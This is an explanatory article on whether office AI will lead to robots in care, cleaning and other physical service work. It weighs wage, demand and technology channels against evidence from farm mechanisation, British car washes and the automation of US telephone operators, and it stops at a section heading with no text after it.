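# Will robots automate physical service jobs after AI displaces office work? Evidence from past and present automation

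## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. It spread through farms, factories and typing pools, and in the 2020s it reached less repetitive office work through large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to write, summarise and program. Many people expect AI to take over cognitive work first, meaning work that produces information and could in principle be done remotely on a computer. They expect robots to take over physical service work next, meaning the in-person work of moving, cleaning, feeding, carrying or caring for people and their things. *Economists Warn* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics thinks robots in warehouses, trucking, hotels and shops could put up to 20% of US jobs at high risk within a decade or two.

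A payroll clerk who checks timesheets and works out overtime and deductions might lose the job when the employer hands those tasks to software. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Fastest declining occupations* (2026), counted 159,600 payroll and timekeeping clerks in 2025, with a median wage of $58,260 a year, and expects 15.9% fewer by 2035. The clerk might consider hotel housekeeping and then care work, which is growing. There were 4.68 million home health and personal care aides in 2025, and the Bureau's *Fastest growing occupations* (2026) projects that their number will rise by 847,300 over the same decade. Their median pay is $35,800, nearly two-fifths less than the clerk's. According to the Bureau's *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*, an aide bathes and dresses clients, moves them in and out of bed, washes dishes, vacuums, shops and cooks. Before taking such a job, the clerk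 would want to know whether robots will take it over next.

The official forecast implies that robots won't automate physical service jobs on a large scale, at least before 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, partly because of AI tools, while an ageing population raises demand for care. Care aides alone would gain more jobs than all of office support loses. But this is weak evidence against widespread automation, because the Bureau is conservative about adjusting its projections for new technology. It does so when, for instance, it has convincing evidence of a long-term structural change, so a care robot that nobody yet sells would hardly affect them.

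### The order claim and the causal claim

The two-step expectation combines two claims that need separate evidence. The order claim is that machines will take over physical service work later than cognitive work. The causal claim is that automating cognitive work will cause or speed up the automation of physical service work.

The order claim can be true while the causal claim is false. Suppose office AI spreads in 2028, and care robots get a little cheaper every year because factories keep buying more motors, cameras and batteries. By 2040, the robots are worth buying. The order claim holds, but the robots would have arrived in 2040 even without office AI, so office AI did not cause them. Office AI could even delay the robots while the order claim remains true. If a million former clerks applied for care jobs and held wages down, care homes might put off buying robots until 2045.

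If the causal claim holds, office layoffs are a warning to the clerk that robots are coming. If only the order claim holds, the layoffs don't help predict when robots will come, and the clerk would do better to watch what robots cost and what they can do.

Published versions of the expectation differ on this point. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note on how fast AI could expand physical production, defend the order claim on the grounds that cognitive tasks are less wide-ranging, especially in AI research, that far more data exists on how people do them, and that they avoid the frictions of the physical world. The note also gives a causal story, in which AI makes people's cognitive work useless and large numbers of them do physical work under AI direction. When human labour reaches its limits, further demand for physical work drives the development of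 robots. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, also describes two phases, with a guessed gap of about five years, but they are different from these two steps. In the first, ordinary automation displaces workers who then find other work, and in the second, AI outcompetes people at most things. Leicht attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of interfacing with the physical world, which fits the order claim but does not bear on the causal claim.

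### Displacement, reinstatement and exposure

Displacement is a fall in demand for workers in tasks that machines take over. A firm that buys software to do its payroll calculations, and then needs one clerk instead of four, has displaced three. Reinstatement is new demand for workers in new or expanded tasks, which offsets displacement. Because each pay run now costs almost nothing, the firm starts paying staff weekly instead of monthly and hires someone to handle the extra queries and corrections. The net loss is two jobs. The new job may not go to one of the three displaced clerks, so it matters where displaced workers go.

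Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or help with, whether or not anyone uses it for them. A March 2026 labour market study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a teacher, who is less exposed than someone whose whole job is remote because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. The study draws on a common scoring method that gives a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Office and administrative jobs score 90% by this method. Anthropic also measured observed exposure, which is based on what people use Claude for at work. On that measure, 30% of US workers scored zero, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers.

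Other measures show the same pattern. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores short-order cooks at 0.043 and dishwashers at 0.041, near the bottom of all occupations. In Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds that exposure rises with the skill a job requires, though only coarsely, whereas earlier automation mainly affected routine manual and clerical work. A routine task follows explicit rules, so programmers could automate it before machine learning. Payroll clerks, who were also exposed to earlier automation, are among the most exposed workers in the International Labour Organization's 2025 index, as summarised in The People Space's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*.

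These scores support half of the order claim, that language models reach office tasks first. But they mostly measure what language models can do. Dishwashers score 0.041 because a chatbot cannot wash dishes, and that score does not measure how close a dishwashing robot is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that low exposure does not make an occupation safe from future technology. High exposure does not imply job loss, either. The Bureau also notes that the theoretical scores assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, so they probably understate what office software can do today.

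### Moravec's paradox

The usual reason for expecting robots to come late is Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. The idea predates language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old.

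Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined seeing, balancing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so well that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. If skills that evolved over a longer time take more effort to copy, arithmetic should be easy to build into a machine and making a bed should be hard. Programmers also cannot write down rules for seeing or moving, because people cannot explain how they do it.

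The paradox describes the machines of 1988 well, but it is less reliable as a law. Recognising faces and voices is also an ancient skill, and software now does both well. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers choose to work on and does not predict which ones will prove hard. The data shortage that Davidson and Hadshar point to is a more mundane explanation for why robots lag at physical work. It also leads to a different forecast, because a company can close a gap in data by paying people to record physical work, while a gap that reflects a billion years of evolution may take longer to close, even with money. Either explanation would support the order claim, but neither bears on whether automating offices would make capable robots arrive sooner.

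### When a robot pays

A robot that can do a job will not necessarily get it. The employer also has to save money, and the break-even condition states when that happens. A machine pays when its yearly cost is below the wages of the labour it saves:

P ÷ L + r × P + M + S < w × H

P is the purchase price and L is the machine's life in years, so P ÷ L is the price per year of use. The interest rate is r. Charging it on the full price every year somewhat overstates the interest but keeps the calculation simple. M is yearly maintenance, S is the yearly cost of the people who supervise the machine, w is the hourly cost of a worker, and H is the number of working hours the machine saves in a year.

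A hypothetical hotel-cleaning robot costs $60,000 and lasts five years, which works out to $12,000 a year. Interest at 5% adds $3,000, maintenance $4,000 and supervision $5,000, for a total of $24,000 a year. If the robot saves 1,500 hours of work a year and cleaners cost $20 an hour, it saves $30,000 in wages, and the hotel is $6,000 a year better off. The same robot would save only $15,000 if cleaners cost $10 an hour, and the hotel would lose $9,000 a year.

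The tipping point in this example is $16 an hour, so a 10% wage cut would not have changed the outcome. A fall in the robot's price can also offset lower wages. At $10 an hour, with other costs fixed, the hotel would break even if the robot's price fell from $60,000 to $24,000. Davidson and Hadshar cite estimates from the bank Goldman Sachs that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, against earlier forecasts of 15% to 20%. At 40% a year, the halved wage delays the robot by less than two years, compared with four to six years at the forecast rates.

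A robot's skill affects H, the hours of work it saves. Suppose that a robot with the same yearly cost could only vacuum, and saved a care aide 150 hours a year. It would save money only if aides cost more than $160 an hour. Wages hardly matter for machines that do a small part of a job. It matters more whether the machine can learn the rest, including how to handle unfamiliar objects by touch as well as sight.

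### Three channels from offices to robots

Office automation can affect the automation of physical service work only by changing something in that inequality. It could do so in three main ways.

The wage channel is the way displaced workers affect service wages and, through them, the incentive to buy robots. In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which CitriniResearch calls a scenario and not a prediction, a product manager earning $180,000 a year loses the job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Thousands of others make similar moves, which lowers pay for existing service and gig workers. Self-driving vehicles then take over the driving. But lower pay for drivers weakens the incentive to buy driverless cars, so the vehicles can take over only if their costs fall faster than drivers' pay.

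If the 752,100 office support jobs that the Bureau expects to disappear led to as many applications for care work, the applicants would equal about 16% of today's aides. They would be spread over ten years, and the Bureau expects the occupation to grow by more than that anyway, so wages need not fall much. Lower wages would slow automation strongly only if AI displaced far more people than the Bureau projects. Even then, wages might not fall. Davidson and Hadshar think that pay for physical work could rise while people do it under AI direction, though they find this less clear if the supply of workers grows a lot. AI direction would also help human workers compete with robots, since a cleaner who gets through more rooms in an hour leaves fewer hours for a robot to save.

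The demand channel is the effect of changed incomes and prices on how much service work people buy. A household that no longer pays for tax advice or software can spend more on restaurants and cleaners, but one that has lost a salary cancels the cleaner. CitriniResearch's scenario depends on lost salaries cutting spending across the economy. More demand for services tends to raise wages and increase the hours of labor that robots could save, while less demand tends to lower both.

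The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, explains why wages rise even in industries where productivity grows slowly. Employers in those industries have to compete for workers with industries where productivity grows quickly. Haircuts therefore become more expensive over the decades, even though barbers don't cut hair any faster.

Leicht expects AI to have this effect in the phase of ordinary automation, raising both the price of human-intensive services and the pay of the people who provide them. That would strengthen the case for robots. But the effect on pay depends on the fast-growing industries still competing for workers. If they are laying people off, care may become expensive relative to software, which costs almost nothing, without care aides earning any more.

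Through the technology channel, better AI speeds up the adoption of robots by making them more capable and cheaper. It can raise H by letting one machine do more of a job, and lower S by letting one person watch more machines. AI could also do much of the engineering. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with abundant AI labour, self-replicating robots might double in number in about a year, though they call their note rough and say they are less confident in its methods. They also expect that even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

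Some of what looks like the technology channel is a shared cause. If one advance in machine learning improves both payroll software and robot vision, the robots would have improved even if no firm had bought the software. The causal claim requires office automation itself to lead to better robots, for example through profits from office AI that pay for robot research, or through AI systems that design better robots. The claim depends heavily on this link being strong, since the wage channel mostly works against robots and the demand channel could go either way.

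### Questions for each case

Every past or present case of automation raises the same questions:

- Which work did machines take over, and which tasks stayed with people?
- Where did the displaced workers go, and how many of them moved into physical service work?
- How long did it take to get from a working machine to common use?
- Did machines take over physical service work afterwards?
- If they did, would it have happened anyway, or did wages, demand or technology carry the effect from one kind of work to the other?

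## Farm machines and car washes: how the supply of workers affects automation

If the wage channel works as the break-even condition implies, employers should buy machines sooner when workers are scarce and later when workers are plentiful. US farming provides two good tests of the effect of scarcity, because a flood in 1927 and a change in immigration policy in 1964 reduced the supply of farm workers for reasons unrelated to new machines. British car washes provide a less clear test of what happens when workers are plentiful.

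### Where US farm workers went

*The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that farms employed 41% of US workers in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. At the start of the century, farmers relied on about 21.6 million work animals for power. They had 920,000 tractors by 1930 and 4.7 million by 1960, but it took until about 1970 for tractors to more or less replace animals.

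*The changing composition of the workforce in the USA*, a table taken from Dordick and Wang (1993), divides workers into four sectors. It shows a somewhat smaller share of the workforce in agriculture than Dimitri and colleagues do, but much the same decline.

| Year | Agriculture (%) | Industry (%) | Services (%) | Information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 35.3 | 26.8 | 25.1 | 12.8 |
| 1910 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |
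| 1920 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| 1930 | 20.4 | 35.3 | 19.8 | 24.5 |
| 1940 | 15.4 | 37.2 | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| 1950 | 11.9 | 38.3 | 19.0 | 30.8 |
| 1960 | 6.0 | 34.8 | 17.2 | 42.0 |
| 1970 | 3.1 | 28.6 | 21.9 | 46.4 |
| 1980 | 2.1 | 22.5 | 28.8 | 46.6 |

Industry's share of the workforce rose 11.5 percentage points between 1900 and 1950, then shrank. Information work, which is roughly cognitive work, grew from 12.8% to 46.6%. Services had a smaller share in 1960 than in 1900, even though agriculture had lost 29 points in between. On balance, the workforce moved from farms into factories and offices rather than physical service work, although these shares do not track individuals and some farmhands surely became janitors and cooks. Displaced clerks cannot count on the same move, because AI is now affecting information work, the sector that grew most.

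Many farm families also moved into other work gradually. About 30% of farmers did some work off the farm in 1930, and by 2002, 93% of farm households had income from outside the farm.

The national figures can't show whether machines displaced farm workers or farmers bought machines because workers had left for better jobs. Both probably happened. To isolate the effect of scarce labour, economists have compared places that suddenly lost workers with similar places that did not.

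### The Mississippi flood of 1927

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) studies a part of the South where white planters grew cotton with low-paid Black labour. Many of the workers were sharecroppers, who farmed a planter's land for a share of the crop. Tractors that could prepare the fields and cultivate the cotton were available well before the 1930s, but southern planters hardly used them because labour was cheap and no practical machine could pick cotton. Planters needed pickers in the autumn and often hired them by the year, so a tractor that did the spring work saved little in wages. A robot that does half of a cleaner's job could also save little in wages if the employer still needs the cleaner for the other half.

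In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, which local planters effectively controlled. Guards beat Black refugees who tried to leave, and planters withheld food from people who refused to work. Many families went to Chicago and other northern cities as soon as they could. LeRoy Percy, a leading planter, thought the loss of labour was the most serious problem planters faced.

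Hornbeck and Naidu studied 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. They compared counties in the same state that had been similar before the 1927 flood but differed in how much of their land flooded. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover. White people moved in, so total population barely changed.

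No county wage data exist for the period, so the study can't show directly that wages rose, which weakens it as a test of whether higher wages lead to automation. Hornbeck and Naidu infer that labour became more expensive, because planters had lost workers with few other options and replaced some of them with workers who had more options. Crop value per person rose in the flooded counties during the 1930s, which fits that inference but does not prove it.

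The effect on machinery is clearer, though it was slow. In 1930, flooded counties had no more farm equipment than the others. By 1940, the value of equipment in a fully flooded county was between 46% and 81% higher than it would have been without the flood, depending on which other differences between counties the estimate allows for. Little of this increase came from tractors, as flooding had added only about one for every 25 farms by then, and planters also kept more mules and horses. Farms in the flooded counties mechanised much further in the 1950s and 1960s, when planters could buy mechanical cotton pickers.

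The gap in spending kept widening, which suggests that planters were not only replacing equipment the flood had ruined. If they had been, spending would have jumped straight after the flood and the gap would then have closed. Counties near other large southern rivers, which did not flood, also showed no similar change. The estimates for 1940 are more convincing than those for 1970, because by 1970 the region had been through a war, the civil rights movement and a much larger migration north.

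Planters do not seem to have gained from the change. Land values did not rise after the flood, though they should have if buyers expected machines to make farms more profitable. Planters had tried hard to keep their workers, and turned to machines when that failed. One large cotton company waited even longer. It experimented with tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War, because the public disapproved of the unemployment they would cause.

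### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero programme allowed US farmers to hire Mexican workers on temporary contracts. By 1964 these workers made up about 11% of the country's seasonal farm labour, according to *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2023). The US government ended the programme that year, mainly to improve pay and conditions for American farm workers by making labour scarcer.

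Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had not. Farms lost access to almost half a million workers, but the study found no detectable effect on the wages or employment of the workers who remained. That result does not fit a model in which growers keep the same crops and methods. San notes that Clemens and colleagues also found evidence that growers adopted existing machines.

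A shortage of workers can lead employers to buy machines without raising wages much, because a machine that is already on sale limits how much they will pay workers. Suppose a harvester pays for itself once pickers cost $2 an hour, and pickers cost $1.90. Growers who are short of pickers will offer up to $2 and then buy harvesters instead, so pay rises by 10 cents at most. If the same is true of robots, they could spread through a service job without any noticeable pay rise beforehand.

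Tomatoes for canning show how fast this can happen. Workers used to pick each field several times as the fruit ripened, filling boxes of about 50 pounds. A machine would have to pick the whole crop at once, but ordinary tomatoes ripened at different times and would not survive the handling. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began selecting tougher tomatoes that ripened together (Miyao and Hartsough 2010). By 1949 he was working with an engineer, Coby Lorenzen, on a machine to harvest them.

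A manufacturer was selling a harvester by 1961, and that year 25 machines picked about half of one percent of California's crop. According to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, machines still picked only 20% of it in 1965, the first year without braceros. They picked 70% in 1966 and 99.9% in 1970. Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) gives similar figures of about 25% for 1965 and 95% for 1970.

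So the end of the programme sped up adoption of a machine that inventors had already spent more than a decade developing. Growers would probably have bought it anyway. UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* reports that it cut harvesting costs by nearly half, though the university developed the machine and has reason to praise it. It also attributes large increases in tomato acreage to the harvester, which created new jobs in fields, transport and processing. That would be reinstatement, but it may not have helped the people who lost work. Schmitz and Seckler's *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (1970) estimated that the research returned about ten times its cost to society, before subtracting the pickers' lost wages. The pickers had no union and received no compensation.

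Lettuce growers depended even more on foreign workers, who did 55% of the seasonal work on the crop, the highest share among the 16 crops that San studied. But no commercial lettuce harvester was available in 1964, and crews still cut most head lettuce by hand. The heads mature at different times and bruise easily, so a machine has to cut only the mature ones and handle them gently. Scarce labour gave growers of both crops a reason to mechanise, but only the tomato growers could do it within a few years.

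Scarcity of workers did affect what people tried to invent. San searched the text of 2,563 harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 for the names of crops. After 1964, patents rose sharply for crops that had used many braceros, compared with crops that had used few, and the difference lasted for more than 15 years. The effect was stronger for tasks that needed a lot of labour. Because San compared crops with each other, some of the difference may reflect inventors switching between crops rather than inventing more. Patents also don't always lead to machines that growers want to buy, as the lettuce example shows. Farm values fell more in the counties that had used more braceros, so the growers, like the planters, were worse off without cheap labour.

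### Hand car washes in Britain

After 2000, groups of workers with sponges and pressure hoses took much of the trade of Britain's automatic car washes. The usual automatic wash at a petrol station is a rollover, a frame with brushes and jets that moves back and forth over a parked car. A larger kind, the conveyor wash, pulls cars through a tunnel.

*Eastern Europeans clean up in the UK* reports that, according to the Petrol Retailers Association, the number of car-washing machines had more than halved in 15 years. The association speaks for garage owners, many of whom own the machines, and it gave the figure while complaining about their competitors. Robohub's *De-automation is a thing* (2016) quotes the journalist Paul Mason, who gave a similar drop, from 9,000 rollover machines to 4,200 in ten years, and put the number of hand washes at 20,000. The hand-wash figure is a guess, because Mason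 thought only a thousand were regulated, but nobody seems to dispute that the number of machines fell sharply.

The study *Abandoned spaces and technology displacement by labour* treats this as labour displacing technology. It links the change to abandoned spaces, where low-cost informal businesses move in and, in effect, regulate themselves. Closed petrol stations left many such spaces. Peter Spencer, managing director of Atlantis, told the trade magazine Forecourt Trader that standalone car washes tended to open on petrol station sites that had closed because of competition from supermarkets.

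Empty sites can't be the whole explanation, because a conveyor wash could also use them. But these sites may suit hand washing better. An operator who could lose the site next year would be unwise to install an expensive machine there, whereas sponges and hoses can be moved elsewhere.

Garage owners blame tax and wage evasion. The Petrol Retailers Association complained that many hand washes took cash, charged no VAT (the British sales tax), and hired unregistered foreign workers, costing the Treasury at least £200 million a year. Some of the VAT advantage may have been legal, since very small businesses don't have to charge VAT. The abuse of workers is better established than the tax estimate. Auto Express' *Government rejects calls for car wash licencing scheme* describes reports of employers who took workers' passports and held the workers in debt bondage, making them work off inflated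 travel costs. The government declined to license hand washes and backed a voluntary scheme instead. The Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority's *Responsible Car Wash Scheme* says that five large supermarkets supported the scheme when it began in 2018.

Drivers may also prefer hand washing. The car-cleaning site GetCarClean argues that a machine follows the same pattern however dirty the car is, and cannot match a skilled person's attention to detail. Mike Ambrose, who runs a car wash company, told Forecourt Trader that machines were much quicker than hand washes and usually cheaper. Ambrose has an interest in promoting machines, but if he is right, hand washes must have won many customers on quality, and the garage owners' complaint about unfair prices matters less.

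Automatic washes did not get worse after 2000, so quality doesn't explain the timing. But more workers did become available. Eight central and eastern European countries joined the European Union in 2004, and Britain immediately gave their citizens the right to work in the country. The most likely explanation is that migration, weak enforcement and vacant land made hand washing cheap again, and that many drivers liked the results. The American studies compared similar places, but no such comparison separates the effects of these causes in Britain.

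### Car washes since 2020

Automatic car washes now seem to be recovering. In Forecourt Trader's *FOCUS ON CAR WASH & VALETING*, the Car Wash Association estimates that hand washes fell from possibly 20,000 before the pandemic to between 5,000 and 6,000. Its chairman, Brian Madderson, told Forecourt Trader that sales of automatic machines were rising and that hand washes were short of staff. He based the sales claim on what he called a straw poll of manufacturers and distributors, and the association has an interest in a comeback. The direction is believable, but neither the original number of hand washes nor the size of the fall is well known.

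Several things changed at once. Automatic washes could stay open during lockdown, according to Tyrepress' *Automated car washes can stay open during lockdown*. Britain ended free movement from the European Union at the start of 2021, so new arrivals could no longer take car-washing jobs without a visa or some other right to work. The main adult minimum wage rose by 46%, from £8.72 an hour in April 2020 to £12.71 in April 2026.

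The break-even condition shows how much that rise could matter. Take a rollover that would replace 2,000 hours of hand washing a year, or 6,000 cars at 20 minutes of labour each. An old estimate in Forecourt Trader put a rollover's maintenance at £3,000 to £4,000 a year. Assume £3,500 for maintenance, £3,000 for supervision, a ten-year life and interest at 5%, and ignore the taxes that employers pay on wages:

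| Hourly wage | Yearly wages saved | Highest machine price that pays |
|---|---|---|
| £6.00 (illegal) | £12,000 | about £37,000 |
| £8.72 (2020 minimum) | £17,440 | about £73,000 |
| £12.71 (2026 minimum) | £25,420 | about £126,000 |

A £90,000 rollover car wash would not have paid for itself in 2020 but would now, if the alternative is legal labour. It still costs more than using workers paid £6 an hour. A conveyor needs more customers because it needs staff at all times and, by the same estimate, about £10,000 of maintenance a year.

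GetCarClean puts a basic automatic wash at £5 to £12. If a hand wash charges £5 and takes 20 minutes of labour, paying the 2026 minimum wage costs £4.24 and leaves 76p for water, rent and profit. Paying £6 an hour leaves £3. A hand wash that obeys the law can therefore compete with the more expensive machines, or charge extra for quality, but it will struggle to match the cheapest ones.

These calculations apply to buying a new machine. A garage that already owns a rollover has spent the money and would save only the running costs by switching it off, so it would normally keep using the machine until it wore out. This may be why the decline took ten or fifteen years, and it suggests that the recovery will also be gradual.

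Minimum wages affect the choice only if employers pay them. In April 2026 the government created the Fair Work Agency to enforce employment rights. *Hundreds named over minimum wage underpayments* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in the first round of naming since then, the government named nearly 660 employers that had underpaid about 27,000 workers by a total of about £4 million. The employers came from many industries, so the figures are weak evidence about car washes. But stricter enforcement would make machines more competitive, as a higher minimum wage would, by making it harder to hire workers for £6 an hour.

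### If displaced office workers take service jobs

The flood and the end of the Bracero programme reduced the supply of labour, whereas former clerks looking for cleaning or care work would increase it. San infers that if AI frees up workers or lowers wages, it will discourage the invention of more labour-saving technology. The causal claim needs the wage channel to have the opposite effect. San's inference assumes that plentiful labour discourages machines about as much as scarce labour encourages them. San did not test this, but the car washes suggest that the effect runs in both directions.

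The supply of workers matters more when a suitable machine is already available. Care work looks more like lettuce than tomatoes, since no robot on the market can do most of an aide's job. Extra applicants would therefore delay few purchases today, though they could make care robots less attractive to develop. Floor cleaning is closer to tomatoes because machines for it already exist, and a hotel that can easily hire cleaners may wait longer before buying one. After the flood, even planters who had lost much of their workforce took about a decade to change their equipment, which is a reason to expect small effects in the first few years.

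Former office workers may also refuse wages that migrants accepted. A migrant can compare a job at a British car wash with pay at home, where the same money may buy much more. A US payroll clerk is more likely to compare care work with the old job, which paid far more. Some clerks could retire early, or live on savings, unemployment benefits or a partner's income while they looked for something better. Wages would then fall by less than one might expect from the number of layoffs. Other clerks have mortgages and would take the first job they could get, as CitriniResearch's product manager does.

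Workers' legal status also affects whether they can refuse low pay. A worker whose employer holds their passport has little choice, and southern planters used laws against vagrancy and against hiring away another planter's workers to limit where Black workers could go. A clerk who is a citizen can quit or report an employer who pays below the minimum. If British hand washes beat machines mainly by underpaying people, displaced office workers are unlikely to produce the same result elsewhere. They might also take care jobs only until they found something better, and an employer who is always training new staff has more reason to consider a robot.

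Minimum wage laws also limit how far new applicants can push down pay. Many care and cleaning jobs in Britain pay close to the legal minimum, so new applicants could fill vacancies without lowering pay much. In the United States, the median care aide earns about $17 an hour for full-time work, and the federal minimum is $7.25. Aides' pay could therefore fall a long way in states without a higher minimum of their own.

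## Telephone operators in the United States, 1920–1940

Harvesters and car washes replaced manual work, but a telephone operator's job was closer to cognitive work because operators mostly took spoken requests and followed fixed rules to connect two people. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened to women's employment when American cities replaced most of their local operators with machines.

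### The operator and the dial

Every telephone line in an area ran to a switchboard at the local exchange, where a light showed that a caller was waiting. The operator asked whom the caller wanted, then plugged a cord into the right socket or passed the call to a second operator to complete the connection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a companion study of AT&T, reports that the first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times, and the second 800 to 1,000. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and looked up numbers.

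AT&T dominated the American telephone business and by the early 1920s was the country's largest employer. It hired mostly young white women as operators, and no Black operators until after 1940. In 1920, about 4% of employed white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 were operators. Up to 40% of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

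Mechanical switches let callers connect their own calls. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit. The switches handled only local calls. Operators still connected long-distance calls and dealt with enquiries and emergencies. Telephone companies also hired technicians, nearly all of them men, to maintain the equipment.

### Comparing cities and following women

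AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert each exchange, and similar cities sometimes got dial service many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. If young women's employment had fallen in Lawrence in the late 1920s but not in Lowell, dial service would be a likely cause.

Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison across 2,845 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, whereas large cities converted one exchange at a time. By 1940, 261 of the 2,845 cities had switched. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switches using an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the comparison allows for different trends in cities of different sizes. Before the switch, young women's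 employment had been changing at similar rates in both groups of cities, which makes the comparison more credible.

City averages show how each new generation of young women fared, but not what became of the operators who lost their jobs. Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's records using FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people building family trees had already attached records from both censuses to the same woman.

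With this method, the study followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, fewer than one in five of those it looked for. Women whose descendants build family trees may not be typical, so the study gives more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace. It also compares the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

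### How many jobs disappeared

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city automated its telephone exchanges. The lost jobs were about 1.5% of all jobs held by young women in those cities.

The national total fell much less. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. By 1940, 60% of AT&T's telephones had dial service. But the census figures imply that the number of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 108,000 to 42,000 during the 1930s, while the number of other operators rose from 74,000 to 110,000. The remaining work was more complex, and the companies wanted experienced people. *Telephone Operators*, a page on the engineering history wiki ETHW, reports that AT&T's operator workforce peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, about thirty years after the company's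 first dial telephones. The number of payroll clerks could also stay high for years after employers stop hiring beginners.

### The next generation found other work

In cities that switched, the share of young women with jobs rose by only an estimated 0.03 percentage points, on an average of about 40%. The margin of error is roughly 0.8 points, and the lost operator jobs accounted for only 0.66 points, so the employment rate alone can't quite rule out that every lost job left one more young woman without work. The growth of other occupations makes that unlikely.

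This table shows how the share of working young women in each job changed after a city switched, in percentage points:

| Job | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 | All 16–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 | −1.51 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 | +0.81 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| Sales clerk | +0.18 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
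| Office machine operator | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Other office clerk | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.26 |

Growth in restaurant work equaled about half of the lost operator jobs, and growth in secretarial work equaled about a third. Teenagers mostly went into restaurants, which paid less than operator jobs, while women in their early twenties were more likely to become typists or secretaries, who earned about as much as operators. The study found no significant increase in domestic work in private households or in nursing.

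If thousands of would-be operators had pushed down restaurant wages, restaurant owners would have had less reason to buy machines. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear sign of lower wages in cities that had switched to dial service. This evidence is weak, because the census first collected wage data in 1940 and the estimates can't rule out a 10% fall. But a fall of that size would not necessarily change whether a machine saves money, as the hotel-cleaning example shows.

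Feigenbaum and Gross think other jobs grew because employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have gone to work for the telephone company, which is a form of reinstatement. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period.

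The researchers also rejected several other explanations. Cheaper telephone calls did not create the jobs, because telephone companies often raised their prices after automating. Young white women did not take a larger share of the growing occupations, so they don't seem to have pushed other workers out. Still, the case for reinstatement is stronger for secretaries than for waitresses. Restaurant jobs did not spread into new industries as secretarial jobs did, and may have grown only because more people were eating out.

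### Existing operators did worse

Women who were already operators when their city switched to dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next census than similar women in cities that had not switched. Their chance of staying in the occupation fell by roughly a third. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job.

Those who kept working ended up in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These figures use the typical pay for each occupation, so they miss any pay cut a woman took without changing occupation.

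The averages probably understate the harm to women who wanted a career on the switchboard. Many young operators would have left within a few years anyway, often to marry, so losing the job did them little harm. An operator of 35 with ten years' experience had more to lose. Some operators moved away, and the older ones were more likely to.

Feigenbaum and Gross do not report how many of these women went into restaurants, but they describe a US Women's Bureau survey, published in 1933, of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, including 10 in shops, 8 in clerical work and 7 on private switchboards. At most four had become waitresses, nurses or beauticians.

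So the women who lost operator jobs and the women who filled the new restaurant jobs were probably mostly different people. A mid-career payroll clerk considering care work is more like the older operators, who often stopped working, than like the teenagers who waited tables instead of joining the telephone company. The shift into care could come mainly from school leavers who would once have become clerks.

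### Why the switch took ninety years

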